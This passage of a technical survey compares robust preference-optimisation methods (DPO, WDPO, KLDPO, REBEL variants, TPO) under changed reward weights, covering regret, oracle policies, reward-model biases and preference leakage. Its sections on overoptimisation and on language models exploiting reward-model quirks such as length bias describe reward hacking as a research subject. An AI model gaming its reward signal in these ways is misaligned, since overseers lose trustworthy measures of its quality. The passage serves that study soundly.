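The second derivative is never negative, so the curve is convex and lies on or below the straight line between its ends. The size of the gap depends on whether the model expresses both emotions in the same text. Suppose one model's texts always score 0.455 for both anger and fear. Half of another model's texts score 0.9 for anger and 0.01 for fear, and the other half score the reverse. Both models average 0.455 on each component, so convex mixing gives them the same score at every weight. At equal weights, geometric mixing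 gives the first model 0.455 and the second 0.095. A geometric sweep therefore does contain information beyond its two ends.

Even under convex mixing, the two averages don't determine the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which model B's answer beats model A's. The win rate also depends on how the reward gaps vary from prompt to prompt. Jian and Yang's ranking accuracy is a measure of this kind. An experimenter who wants a sweep to provide more information than the two averages should also report the win rate at each weight.

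### How good could any model be?

Calculating the regret requires the best attainable score at each weight, $V^*(\alpha) = \max_\pi V_\pi(\alpha)$. Each candidate model's score is a straight line in $\alpha$, and the best score at any weight is the highest line there. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) explains this with a mine whose owner chooses between plans that yield different amounts of several minerals. The yields are fixed, but prices change daily, so the most profitable plan can change too. With a finite number of plans, the best attainable revenue is a convex curve made of straight pieces.

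The proof of convexity takes one line. Let $\alpha = ta + (1-t)b$ lie between two weights $a$ and $b$, and let $\pi$ be the best model at $\alpha$. Then

$$V^*(\alpha) = t\,V_\pi(a) + (1-t)\,V_\pi(b) \le t\,V^*(a) + (1-t)\,V^*(b),$$

because $\pi$ can do no better at $a$ or $b$ than the best model there. Regret is this convex curve minus the straight line of the model under test, so regret is convex as well. A convex function on an interval is highest at one of the ends. To find the worst regret for any weight between 0.2 and 0.8, an experimenter only has to look at 0.2 and 0.8.

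The next table adds a third model, C, which averages 0.7 on anger and 0.2 on fear. In this example, the three models are the only ones available.

| Weight on anger ($\alpha$) | A | B | C | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0 |
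| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Model B has the smallest worst-case regret, 0.25, and would be the safest choice if nothing is known about the future weights. A would be the better choice if the weight on anger is known to stay below 0.4.

A few oracle policies are enough to bound the best score at the weights between them. The best score at a given weight is at least the highest score any of these oracles gets there and, by convexity, at most the height of the chord joining the best scores at the two neighbouring oracle weights. If A and C are the true optima at weights 0 and 1, the best score at weight 0.6 is between 0.50 and 0.74. Adding B as the optimum at 0.5 narrows this to between 0.51 and 0.56.

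The argument requires the same set of candidate models at every weight, for example all models within a fixed distance of the reference model. It also holds if the penalty for moving away from the reference model counts as part of the score. It can fail when the experimenter trains each oracle with the penalty but compares raw rewards, because some oracles will have moved further from the reference model than others.

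### Building an oracle for every weight from two models

Training a separate oracle policy for each of eleven weights, with three seeds each, takes 33 runs. In theory two models are enough. The penalised optimum for a reward $r$ multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the optima for $r_1$ alone and $r_2$ alone, with the same reference model and the same $\beta$. Then

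$$\pi_1^{\alpha}\,\pi_2^{1-\alpha} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha + (1-\alpha)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha r_1 + (1-\alpha) r_2}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, \exp(r_\alpha/\beta) \;\propto\; \pi_\alpha^* .$$

The normalizing constants depend only on the prompt, so they cancel. The optimum for the mixed reward is a geometric mixture of the two single-reward optima, even though the rewards mix by addition.

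This is different from using one model for some conversations and the other for the rest. Suppose there are three possible answers about cleaning products: one gives blunt facts, one gives the facts with a warning, and one is merely cautious. The helpfulness optimum gives them probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and the harmlessness optimum 1%, 29% and 70%. Choosing between the models at random would produce the facts with a warning only 29% of the time. The optimum for equal weights produces that answer 63% of the time, because neither component gives it a very low score.

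In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the formula to serve users with different priorities without retraining. Computing it exactly would require summing over every possible answer, so their method combines the models' predictions one token at a time. On a helpful-assistant task, the method did worse than retraining when balancing harmlessness against humour, though retraining required more compute. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) uses the same decomposition and adds another model, which makes answers that score badly on any one reward less likely.

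For a gold-reward experiment, the token-by-token version provides an approximate oracle that takes little compute. It should not be the only oracle, because any shortfall in the approximation would make regret look smaller than it is. A few fully trained oracles, particularly at the ends of the range, would show how large that shortfall is.

### What can a flat line hide?

In a chart of raw scores, the slope of a line depends on where the reward models' zero points happen to lie, so a flat line doesn't necessarily mean that a method is robust, or a falling line that it is fragile. Adding 0.6 to every anger score would change nobody's preferences, yet it would turn model A's line, which falls from 0.8 to 0.2, into a flat one at 0.8. The differences between models, the crossing point and the regret would stay the same.

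Even when both components have the same zero point and scale, some weights make high scores harder to attain. Suppose the starting model's answers to a prompt have component scores that are jointly Gaussian, with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. DPO trained to the optimum for $r_{\alpha_0}$ then raises the average of $r_\alpha$ by

$$c\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\; v(\alpha)},$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the two mixture rewards, $v(\alpha)$ is the variance of $r_\alpha$ (both as in the estimate of flipped labels) and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far a model's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's. An oracle policy at the same distance has $c = 1$. With uncorrelated components, the oracle's gain is 29% smaller at $\alpha = 0.5$ than at 0 or 1. A raw score that sags in the middle is therefore no sign of trouble.

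Under these assumptions, the model's gain divided by the oracle's equals the correlation $c$, so $c$ is also the share of the attainable improvement that the model still achieves after the shift.

| Correlation between the components | Share of gain kept, 0.4 to 0.6 | Share of gain kept, 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 79% | −4% |
| 0 | 92% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 99.6% | 96% |

When the components correlate at 0.9, ordinary DPO keeps nearly all of its gain after a complete reversal of priorities, so an experiment with such components could hardly show that another method is more robust. Real scores are not exactly Gaussian, especially after heavy training, so the table is only a rough guide to which shifts are worth studying.

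A model can also look robust because it has learned very little. Suppose the starting model in the emotion test averages 0.575 on anger and 0.5 on fear, and that ordinary training moves it in a straight line towards model A. A third of the way there, it scores 0.45 and 0.6, the same as model B. Ordinary DPO stopped early could therefore look like a robust method. At $\alpha = 1$, the starting model would score 0.575, higher than both A and B.

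To rule this out, the experimenter has to compare methods at equal distance from the reference model. This distance is easy to measure for a model trained with DPO, because the KL is the average of $s_\theta(y)/\beta$ over answers sampled from the model. Giving every method the same number of epochs, as Xu and colleagues did in their ArmoRM experiments, doesn't ensure equal distance, because a changed loss can move the model faster or slower. Using the same $\beta$ doesn't ensure it either. In the Gaussian example with uncorrelated components, the optimum at $\alpha = 0.5$ has half the KL of the optimum at 0 or 1.

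KL is an imperfect measure of how much a model has been optimized. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than choosing the best of several sampled answers to get the same improvement. They also point out that a model can change in ways that raise KL without affecting the reward. The safest comparison is to plot regret against KL distance for several checkpoints of each method. If a robust method has lower regret than ordinary DPO at every distance, early stopping can't explain the difference.

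### How far can the judge be trusted?

Within the experiment, a gold reward model is right by definition, but the trained model can still learn its preferences imperfectly. Gao and colleagues measured this by optimizing language models against proxy reward models and tracking the gold score. At first both scores rose. Then the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising, which is called *overoptimization*. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the change in the gold score closely followed

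$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \ln d).$$

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. The gold score with this method peaks at $d = a/2b$. Gao and colleagues chose that formula after looking at $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the result for $n$ up to 60,000. The constants $a$ and $b$ depended on the size of the proxy and its training data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

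The language models in that 2022 work were versions of GPT-3. Later researchers found ways to reduce overoptimization. Coste and colleagues, for example, trained five proxies that differed only in their random seed and gave each answer the lowest of the five scores. This practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-$n$ sampling.

Overoptimization matters for reweighting because DPO also learns from a limited set of labels, and $s_\theta$ is in effect a proxy for the mixture reward. A model that has trained for too long may score badly at $\alpha = 0.8$ because it scores badly everywhere. Scoring every checkpoint under the training weights as well tests for this. If that score has already peaked and fallen, overtraining explains at least part of the poor score at $\alpha = 0.8$.

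None of this measures the gap between the gold scores and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their set-up. Recent tests suggest that the gap is considerable. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on prompts with four answers, usually one good and three bad, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model in the results picked the right answer 97% of the time on safety, 85% on factual accuracy, 78% on mathematics and 66% on instructions such as avoiding a certain letter. A harmlessness component may therefore be much more reliable than a correctness component in the same mixture. If so, shifting weight between them changes how accurately the mixture judges answers, as well as the priorities it represents.

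The benchmark also includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score red and green about the same. If it scores red higher, and the experimenter always labels the higher-scoring answer as better, the training data will contain an arbitrary preference for red that is as strong as the preference for true answers over false ones.

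High accuracy does not guarantee that a reward model is good to train against. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and the quality of answers chosen by best-of-$n$ sampling. In reinforcement learning, however, reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, and some high-scoring reward models produced poor ones because they and the language model being trained came from different base models.

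Some reward model errors are systematic. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, for the preference for long answers seen in earlier models. It paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers of about 170 words and with correct answers of about 480 words. An older reward model did favour the longer version. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one, apparently because their developers had overcorrected.

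All five reward models became less accurate when the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A user's wrong suggestion also led them to favour the wrong answer on 24% to 63% of the questions they could otherwise answer, depending on the model.

Biases like these can produce a false appearance of robustness. Suppose each component score is the sum of true quality $q_i$ and a bonus of $b_i$ per word, and let $L$ be the answer's length. Then

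$$r_\alpha = \alpha q_1 + (1-\alpha) q_2 + \big[\alpha b_1 + (1-\alpha) b_2\big] L .$$

If both components have the same length bias, the bracket equals that bias at every $\alpha$. The whole line then rises for a training method that happens to produce longer answers, and the method appears to do better for every simulated population. If the bias is the newer, opposite one, the method with shorter answers benefits instead. When the two components have different biases, the line tilts, and an effect of length looks like a trade-off between priorities.

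Reporting each method's average answer length would reveal the most obvious cases. Correcting for length is harder. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that longer answers sometimes score higher because they contain more useful information, so removing all correlation between length and score would remove some real quality. It also cites work in which training a model to exploit either length bias or bias towards agreeing with users increased both. Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by removing one direction from a reward model's internal activations. The same approach failed for agreement with users because it could not reduce wrong agreement without also reducing justified agreement or causing other problems.

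### When the same model labels and grades

In their multi-objective test, Xu and colleagues used ArmoRM both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the trained models. They scored the models on four individual objectives and on ArmoRM's overall score. Three of these five measures played no part in training, but they are not independent of the other two because all 19 of ArmoRM's objectives are linear readings of the same internal state of one network, as *reward-lens* (2026) describes. If that state reflects length or a confident tone more than it should, many of the 19 scores may share the error. A language model that learned to exploit this error when trained on "correctness" could then also score higher on "honesty".

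A separate part of ArmoRM sets the 19 weights behind the overall score for each prompt, so the overall score doesn't correspond to any single set of evaluation weights. Switching to the overall score therefore changes the weights by a different amount on every prompt.

ArmoRM topped the original RewardBench ranking on release, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). But Malik and colleagues found that leading models on that ranking scored 20 or more points lower on the newer benchmark. *Reward Auditor* (2025) also found statistically significant weaknesses in ArmoRM under two of ten ways of altering the text, in one part of an audit of 26 reward models.

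Direct evidence that judges favour models that have learned from them comes from a somewhat different set-up. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned smaller "student" models on the answers. The same three models then judged the students against each other. The researchers measured the percentage by which a student's win rate when judged by its own teacher exceeded its average win rate across the two teachers being compared. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the excess was 24% with one base model and 28% with another. If a student's average win rate were 50%, an excess of 24% would mean that it won 62% of the time when judged by its own teacher and 38% when judged by the other.

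For GPT-4o and Llama, the excess was close to zero. This may mean that neither judge favoured its own student, but the measure would give the same result if the judges shared a bias, because comparing their verdicts cancels it out.

In that experiment, the students copied whole answers from their teachers. In a gold-reward experiment, the language model is trained only on which of two answers the reward model scored higher, so it has less to copy. But DPO pushes the language model directly towards whatever separates preferred answers from rejected ones, including any quirk of the reward model.

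The remedy is to grade with a second reward model that was not used for labelling, preferably one with a different base model and training data. It has to score helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the experimenter has to rescale its scores so that the typical reward gap matches the original model's and a given weight has the same effect with both. Each trained model then has two lines, one per reward model, and a claim that one method is more robust should hold for both.

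The oracle policy is a useful test of the second judge. Under the evaluation weights, the oracle should beat the model trained on the old weights with either judge. If its lead disappears with the second judge, most of what it gained from the new labels was specific to the first reward model, and the regret has little to do with the simulated users' priorities.

Finding an independent judge may be difficult. Fein and colleagues note that text from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families is common in the public preference datasets that developers use to train reward models, and all five reward models they tested penalized hedging. Two judges can therefore agree and both be wrong. Human comparisons on a few hundred of the test prompts would help catch these shared errors, provided the sample includes prompts on which the judges agree.

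## What have experiments with changed weights found?

Three teams have trained language models under one set of weights and tested them under another. In all three studies, ordinary DPO got worse as the test weights moved further from the training weights, and at least one robust method beat it under the new weights. Which robust methods helped differed between studies. In the most recent one, a method that had looked reliable in the earlier two did worse than ordinary DPO on one of two base models.

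Most of the robust methods are versions of distributionally robust DPO, which minimises the worst loss over many possible data distributions instead of the loss on the training data alone:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss on a preference pair $z$. The ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution within a chosen radius of the training data. Researchers have data from only one of these distributions, so they must approximate the inner maximum.

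### Anger and fear with GPT-2

Xu and colleagues approximated it in two ways. Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) adds a penalty for how sharply the loss changes when the model's numerical representation of the text changes slightly. Kullback–Leibler DPO (KLDPO) gives more weight to pairs on which the model has a high loss. In one of their settings, a pair whose loss is 0.1 above average counts 2.7 times as much as a pair with average loss.

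In the emotion test, GPT-2 was trained with a weight of 0.1 on anger and 0.9 on fear, then evaluated as the weight moved towards anger. DPO, WDPO and KLDPO each ran for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) with the same learning rate. DPO did best near the training weights, and its score fell considerably as the weight on anger grew. The scores for WDPO and KLDPO stayed fairly level across the range and were higher than DPO's under the shifted weights. The pattern was the same for convex and geometric mixtures.

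The results appear only as curves, and neither the text nor the tables give error estimates. Under convex mixing, a level line means the robust models' texts scored about the same for both emotions. The comparison also leaves out GPT-2 before preference training. If it already wrote more fearful texts than angry ones, part of DPO's downward slope came from the starting model.

### Pairs of quality scores with Llama

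For their second benchmark, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on labels from equally weighted pairs of ArmoRM objectives. The pairs were truthfulness with complexity, helpfulness with coherence, and correctness with helpfulness. They then scored each model separately on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five measures for all three training pairs.

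The paper describes three of the five measures as unseen in training, but that holds only for the models trained on correctness and helpfulness. For the models trained on truthfulness and complexity, all five were new. Their evaluation therefore puts all the weight on objectives that had none in training, and a model can do well only to the extent that those objectives agree with the ones it was trained on.

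For the models trained on correctness and helpfulness, both training objectives are among the five measures, and the robust models scored higher than DPO on both. They must therefore also have scored higher on every convex mixture of the two, including the equal mixture used to label the training data. Because DPO scored lower even under its own training weights, its lower scores under other weights are weak evidence that WDPO and KLDPO cope better with changed weights. DPO may have trained for too long. All the models in this comparison trained for four epochs, but in a separate test with the same base model, Xu and colleagues found that DPO did best after two.

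They also trained with equal weights on slightly different pairs and evaluated at weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. For honesty and complexity, both robust methods were clearly ahead of DPO at both ends of the range. For helpfulness and coherence, WDPO was particularly robust at both penalty strengths tested. For truthfulness and complexity, both methods held up better than DPO.

### A leaderboard that does not change the weights

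Xu and colleagues report their most detailed numbers for a third test, but it doesn't provide evidence about changed weights. They sampled ten answers to each prompt, used ArmoRM's overall score to pick the best and worst as a training pair, and tested the trained models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. These benchmarks score answers as right or wrong regardless of what the user cares about, so they can measure whether preference training damaged a model's abilities but not whether the model suits people with other priorities.

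With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, KLDPO raised the score for instruction following from 62% to as much as 75%, and the score for mathematics from 3% to as much as 24%. But it lowered the score for multistep reasoning from 44% to about 35%.

But the DPO baseline run seems to have gone badly, which may explain much of KLDPO's apparent advantage. It scored 3% in mathematics, below the 7–8% that DPO reached with the 1-billion-parameter model. Jian and Yang trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on other data and got 19.5% in mathematics and 75.4% in instruction following, which is close to KLDPO's results.

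### Matching reward gaps instead of labels

Sahu and Wells repeated the emotion and ArmoRM benchmarks with four more methods. REBEL trains the language model to match the reward gap itself. W-REBEL and KL-REBEL modify REBEL the way WDPO and KLDPO modify DPO. χ²-REBEL trains only on pairs whose loss exceeds a threshold, and gives them more weight the further their loss is above it.

They again trained GPT-2 with a weight of 0.1 on anger, then scored its texts for 64 held-out prompts at weights from 0 to 1. DPO and REBEL did well at the training weights, but their scores fell linearly as the weight on anger grew. Under convex mixing, any decline must be linear. WDPO and KLDPO improved modestly on DPO, W-REBEL and KL-REBEL did better, and χ²-REBEL was the most stable. These results agree with Xu and colleagues that robust training helps, but the "modest" gains for WDPO and KLDPO fall short of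 the steady performance reported earlier.

Sixty-four prompts are too few to rank seven methods reliably. If the scores of individual texts have a standard deviation of about 0.3, the difference between two methods' averages has a 95% margin of error of about 0.10. Sahu and Wells give no error estimates for this test in their text.

The comparison between REBEL and DPO is also uneven because the two methods learn from different information. The experimenters sampled DPO's labels from the raw emotion scores, so many of its 2,560 labels (40 batches of 64 new pairs) were close to random. REBEL received the exact reward gap for each pair, so part of its lead over DPO could come from cleaner data. This difference doesn't affect the comparison of WDPO and KLDPO with DPO, since all three learn from labels.

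In the main text, the emotion classifier gives each emotion a separate score, as in the original benchmark, but in the appendix it picks one emotion per text, and its probabilities for the different emotions serve as the rewards. If the appendix is right, the probabilities add up to one, so no text could score highly for both anger and fear. No model could then average more than 0.5 at equal weights, so a fully stable model, whose score is the same at all weights, would score at most 0.5. A model that wrote purely fearful texts would score 0.9 at the training weights, at least 0.4 more than a fully stable model.

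For the ArmoRM benchmark, Sahu and Wells used 128 test prompts and the same five measures. DPO and REBEL scored noticeably lower on honesty, coherence and the overall score, the three measures not used in training. WDPO and KLDPO recovered some of the loss, and the robust versions of REBEL recovered more.

The size of the shift is unclear because Sahu and Wells describe the training objectives as equally weighted, then give the training weight as 0.1 in the next sentence. The earlier Gaussian estimate, which assumes uncorrelated objectives on equal scales, implies that moving from equal weights to either objective alone flips 25% of the labels. Starting from weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the move flips 4% of the labels if the evaluation uses only the heavier objective, and 46% if it uses only the lighter one.

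### A test on human labels

Sahu and Wells also tested whether models trained on ArmoRM's labels agree with people. They trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on pairs chosen by ArmoRM's overall score, then tested them on up to 1,024 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF). A model counts as agreeing with the human on a pair if training raised the probability of the human's preferred answer relative to the other answer. The models don't write their own answers in this test.

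| Method | Win rate, Llama-1B | Win rate, Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| WDPO | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| KLDPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| W-REBEL | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| KL-REBEL | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| χ²-REBEL | 77.3% | 78.0% |

The methods rank in the same order for both model sizes, which is some evidence that the order is real. With the smaller model, the published error values range from 1.2 to 1.6 points. Sahu and Wells don't define them, but they are close to the standard error that 1,024 pairs would produce. If they are standard errors, KLDPO's 2.0-point lead over DPO could easily be chance, while χ²-REBEL's 5.2-point lead is about two and a half times the standard error of the difference. All the methods were tested on the same pairs, so comparing them pair by pair would probably measure the differences more precisely.

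REBEL without robust adjustment accounts for 1.7 of those 5.2 points and does about as well as WDPO and KLDPO. Only the remaining 3.5 points can come from the robust adjustment.

There is also some doubt about whether this test used unfamiliar data. According to the main text, no HH-RLHF pairs were used for training. But the appendix describes holding out a small share of these pairs for evaluation and training on the rest, although it also mentions training on other sources.

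Nobody knows which weights lie behind the human labels, so we can't tell how large a shift in preferences the result corresponds to. Separate win rates for the pairs judged on helpfulness and on harmlessness would have shown whether a method improved on one while getting worse on the other.

### A complete reversal of the weights

Of these experiments, only Jian and Yang's has both repeated training runs and a full table of results under changed weights. Their method, TPO, guards simultaneously against a different mix of prompt groups, small changes to the prompts, and a fraction of reversed labels. On the emotion benchmark, they trained with a weight of 0.2 on anger and tested with a weight of 0.8.

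They tested three other changes. In the first, they sorted the data into six clusters and changed the clusters' shares from very unequal (40% for the largest and 3% for the smallest) to equal. In the second, they replaced at most one word in each prompt with a synonym. The third combined both changes with the new weights. The base models were Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

The table reports ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the trained model favours the answer labelled as better. Each figure is an average over three runs with different random seeds. The table includes Dr.DPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy data, and versions of TPO, each with only one of its three protections switched on.

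| Base model and method | No change | New group shares | New prompts | New weights | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-0.5B** | | | | | |
| DPO | 86.87 | 81.80 | 83.17 | 82.93 | 82.60 |
| Dr.DPO | 84.81 | 81.65 | 82.75 | 82.24 | 81.27 |
| WDPO | 84.87 | 82.72 | 85.08 | 84.01 | 84.21 |
| TPO, groups only | 84.90 | 82.96 | 83.46 | 82.31 | 82.06 |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.93 | 82.84 | 84.69 | 85.02 | 84.37 |
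| TPO, labels only | 85.64 | 82.77 | 84.30 | 83.28 | 83.24 |
| TPO | 86.95 | 84.61 | 85.47 | 85.44 | 85.25 |
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | | | |
| DPO | 88.75 | 88.23 | 87.81 | 86.91 | 87.44 |
| Dr.DPO | 84.16 | 84.65 | 83.73 | 82.87 | 85.51 |
| WDPO | 87.53 | 87.24 | 87.78 | 85.28 | 86.71 |
| TPO, groups only | 89.03 | 88.61 | 88.32 | 86.94 | 87.54 |
| TPO, prompts only | 89.78 | 88.50 | 88.71 | 87.30 | 87.63 |
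| TPO, labels only | 89.75 | 89.00 | 89.00 | 87.40 | 87.87 |
| TPO | 90.57 | 89.11 | 89.14 | 88.25 | 88.31 |

The results on Qwen fit those of the earlier papers. When the weights changed, DPO fell from 86.87% to 82.93%, while WDPO fell only from 84.87% to 84.01%. WDPO scored two points lower than DPO under the old weights and about one point higher under the new ones, a trade-off expected of a robust method.

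On Llama, WDPO scored 85.28% under the new weights and DPO scored 86.91%. WDPO started lower and fell further, by 2.25 points compared with 1.84 for DPO. The standard deviations across runs were 0.96 for WDPO and 0.22 for DPO, so the gap between the two scores is larger than chance would usually produce, although each method had only three runs.

TPO had the highest average accuracy under the new weights on both base models, but it lost less accuracy than DPO only on Qwen. On Llama, TPO lost 2.32 points, and its lead over DPO fell from 1.82 points to 1.34. A developer might well choose TPO based on these results, but it finished first on Llama because it had learned the old preferences better, not because it was less sensitive to the new ones.

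Under the new weights on Qwen, TPO with only its protection against reversed labels scored just 0.35 points more than DPO, while TPO with only its protection against altered prompts scored 2.09 points more. On Llama, the two versions of TPO scored nearly the same. These results are surprising because the protection against reversed labels ought to matter most when preferences change.

Some results suggest that the test conditions are milder or less orderly than described. On Llama, every method did better under all three changes together than under the new weights alone, possibly because equal group shares include more examples from clusters whose new labels are easier to predict. The synonym test may change little, because each prompt is only four tokens long and the substitution list covers only six words. Jian and Yang don't say whether the test at 0.8 relabels the same pairs of answers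 or picks a new best and worst answer from each set of eight.

On Llama under the new weights, accuracy on the worst-performing cluster was 81.42% for DPO, 81.31% for TPO and 79.73% for WDPO. The higher average therefore did not come with higher accuracy on the worst-performing cluster.

TPO's advantage was bigger with larger models. On Qwen2.5-3B, changing the weights lowered DPO's accuracy from 78.60% to 73.97%, while TPO's rose from 79.69% to 80.14%. On Llama-3.2-3B, DPO's accuracy fell from 85.24% to 82.74%, and TPO's from 90.55% to 87.36%. But DPO did eight points worse on the larger Qwen model than on the smaller one even when the weights were unchanged, so its training settings may not have suited the larger model. Jian and Yang give no standard deviations for these two models and did not test WDPO on them.

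### Comparing the studies

| Study and test | Base model | Training weights | Evaluation | Sample and repeats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, emotions | GPT-2 | 0.1 on anger | Shift towards anger, average reward | No error estimates in text | DPO falls, WDPO and KLDPO stay level |
| Xu and colleagues, ArmoRM | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.5 | Seven weights and five single measures, average reward | No error estimates in text | WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO |
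| Sahu and Wells, emotions | GPT-2 | 0.1 on anger | Weights from 0 to 1, average reward | 64 prompts, no error estimates in text | χ²-REBEL most stable, WDPO and KLDPO modestly better than DPO |
| Sahu and Wells, ArmoRM | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.5 or 0.1 | Five single measures, average reward | 128 prompts, no error estimates in text | Robust REBEL versions best, then WDPO and KLDPO |
| Sahu and Wells, human labels | Llama-1B and 8B | ArmoRM's overall score | Human labels, ranking | Up to 1,024 pairs, undefined ± values | Llama-1B: DPO 72.1, KLDPO 74.1, χ²-REBEL 77.3 |
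| Jian and Yang, emotions | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.2 on anger | 0.8 on anger, ranking | Three seeds | DPO 82.93, WDPO 84.01, TPO 85.44 |
| Jian and Yang, emotions | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.2 on anger | 0.8 on anger, ranking | Three seeds | DPO 86.91, WDPO 85.28, TPO 88.25 |

Xu and colleagues got good results for WDPO with Llama, so the choice of base model can't by itself explain why WDPO did badly for Jian and Yang, who also used Llama. But the two studies used different tests. Xu and colleagues scored answers that the trained models wrote, while Jian and Yang checked how the trained models ranked existing answers, and a model can get better at one without getting better at the other. The training pairs also differed. Xu and colleagues used two answers per prompt, while Jian and Yang used the best and worst of eight, and changing the weights is less likely to reverse the order of those two.

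Results for WDPO also conflict in tests where the weights don't change. On the leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found that WDPO raised the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's score for instruction following from 48% to as much as 52%. Jian and Yang trained the same model on different data and found that WDPO lowered the score from 51.3% to 47.9%. This suggests that WDPO's effect depends heavily on the details of training.

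A robust method has at least one extra setting to tune, such as the radius or the size of a penalty, that must be chosen without access to the future weights. Jian and Yang did this properly by choosing settings on validation data labelled with the old weights. But the search ranges they list for TPO allow 640 combinations. For the other methods, they searched what they call comparable ranges or kept published defaults, and ordinary DPO has far fewer settings to adjust. A wider search could account for some of TPO's lead, particularly the lead it had before the weights changed. Xu and colleagues show results for several settings of WDPO and KLDPO but give no rule for choosing one.

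The experiments with deliberately changed weights used small models, with at most 3 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model appears only in tests where the evaluation weights are unknown or irrelevant. Larger models might follow the training labels more closely and so lose more performance when the weights change, or they might write answers that do well on several criteria at once.

None of these experiments mixes a helpfulness reward with a harmlessness reward, which also limits what we can conclude from them about assistants.

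### Aiming at the weights directly

WDPO and KLDPO guard against small changes of any kind in the data, including changes to the prompts and answers. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* proposes guarding only against changes in the labels. It argues that collecting more data won't settle what people prefer, while developers who repeat DPO in rounds keep replacing the prompts and answers anyway. Mandal and colleagues instead aim their robust DPO at changes in the prompts. Varying only the labels more closely matches a change of weights, though it still allows labels to flip on pairs where every component ranks the answers the same way.

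*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, 2026) also uses a set of possible preferences, but no reward. Its method trains a model to keep a high win rate against a rival model, even under the least favourable preferences in the set. In experiments with small games and language models, it was more robust to perturbed preferences than methods that optimise for the training preferences alone.

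When the component rewards are available during training, a method can guard against new weights directly. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) does this with an adversary that chooses the weights the model trains on. The paper includes a short proof that training for the average user isn't enough. Suppose 10% of users hold unusual weights, and a change to the model would raise everyone else's score by $\Delta$ and lower theirs by $\Delta$. The average score would rise by $0.9\Delta - 0.1\Delta = 0.8\Delta$, so average-case training makes the change. If the unusual users were already the worst served, the lowest score would fall by $\Delta$, so worst-case training avoids it.

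For a convex mixture, a model's average score is a straight line in $\alpha$, so its lowest value over all possible weights is the smaller of its two component averages. Worst-case training over every possible weight therefore favors the model whose smaller average is highest. In the earlier example of models A, B and C, the smaller averages were 0.2, 0.45 and 0.2, so it would pick B. The choice depends on the scales of the rewards. If every fear score were 0.5 higher, anger would be the lower average for A and B, and worst-case training would pick C.

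*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same principle while the model writes its answer by favouring text that does well on whichever objective currently scores worst. The method needs no retraining when the list of objectives changes, and no information about the user.

A model doesn't need to be robust to every possible set of weights if the new weights are known. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) presents LambdaMix, which trains two small add-on modules together and blends them according to the weights a user requests. One test used helpfulness and harmlessness as the two components, with Qwen3.5-9B as a base model. Varying the requested weights changed the average helpfulness score by up to 1.9 points and the harmlessness score by up to 2.0, compared with 0.3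 and 0.4 when the weights were only written into the prompt. This test measures how well a model follows weights it is given, whereas WDPO, KLDPO and TPO address cases where the new weights are unknown.

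## Why might robust training help under new weights?

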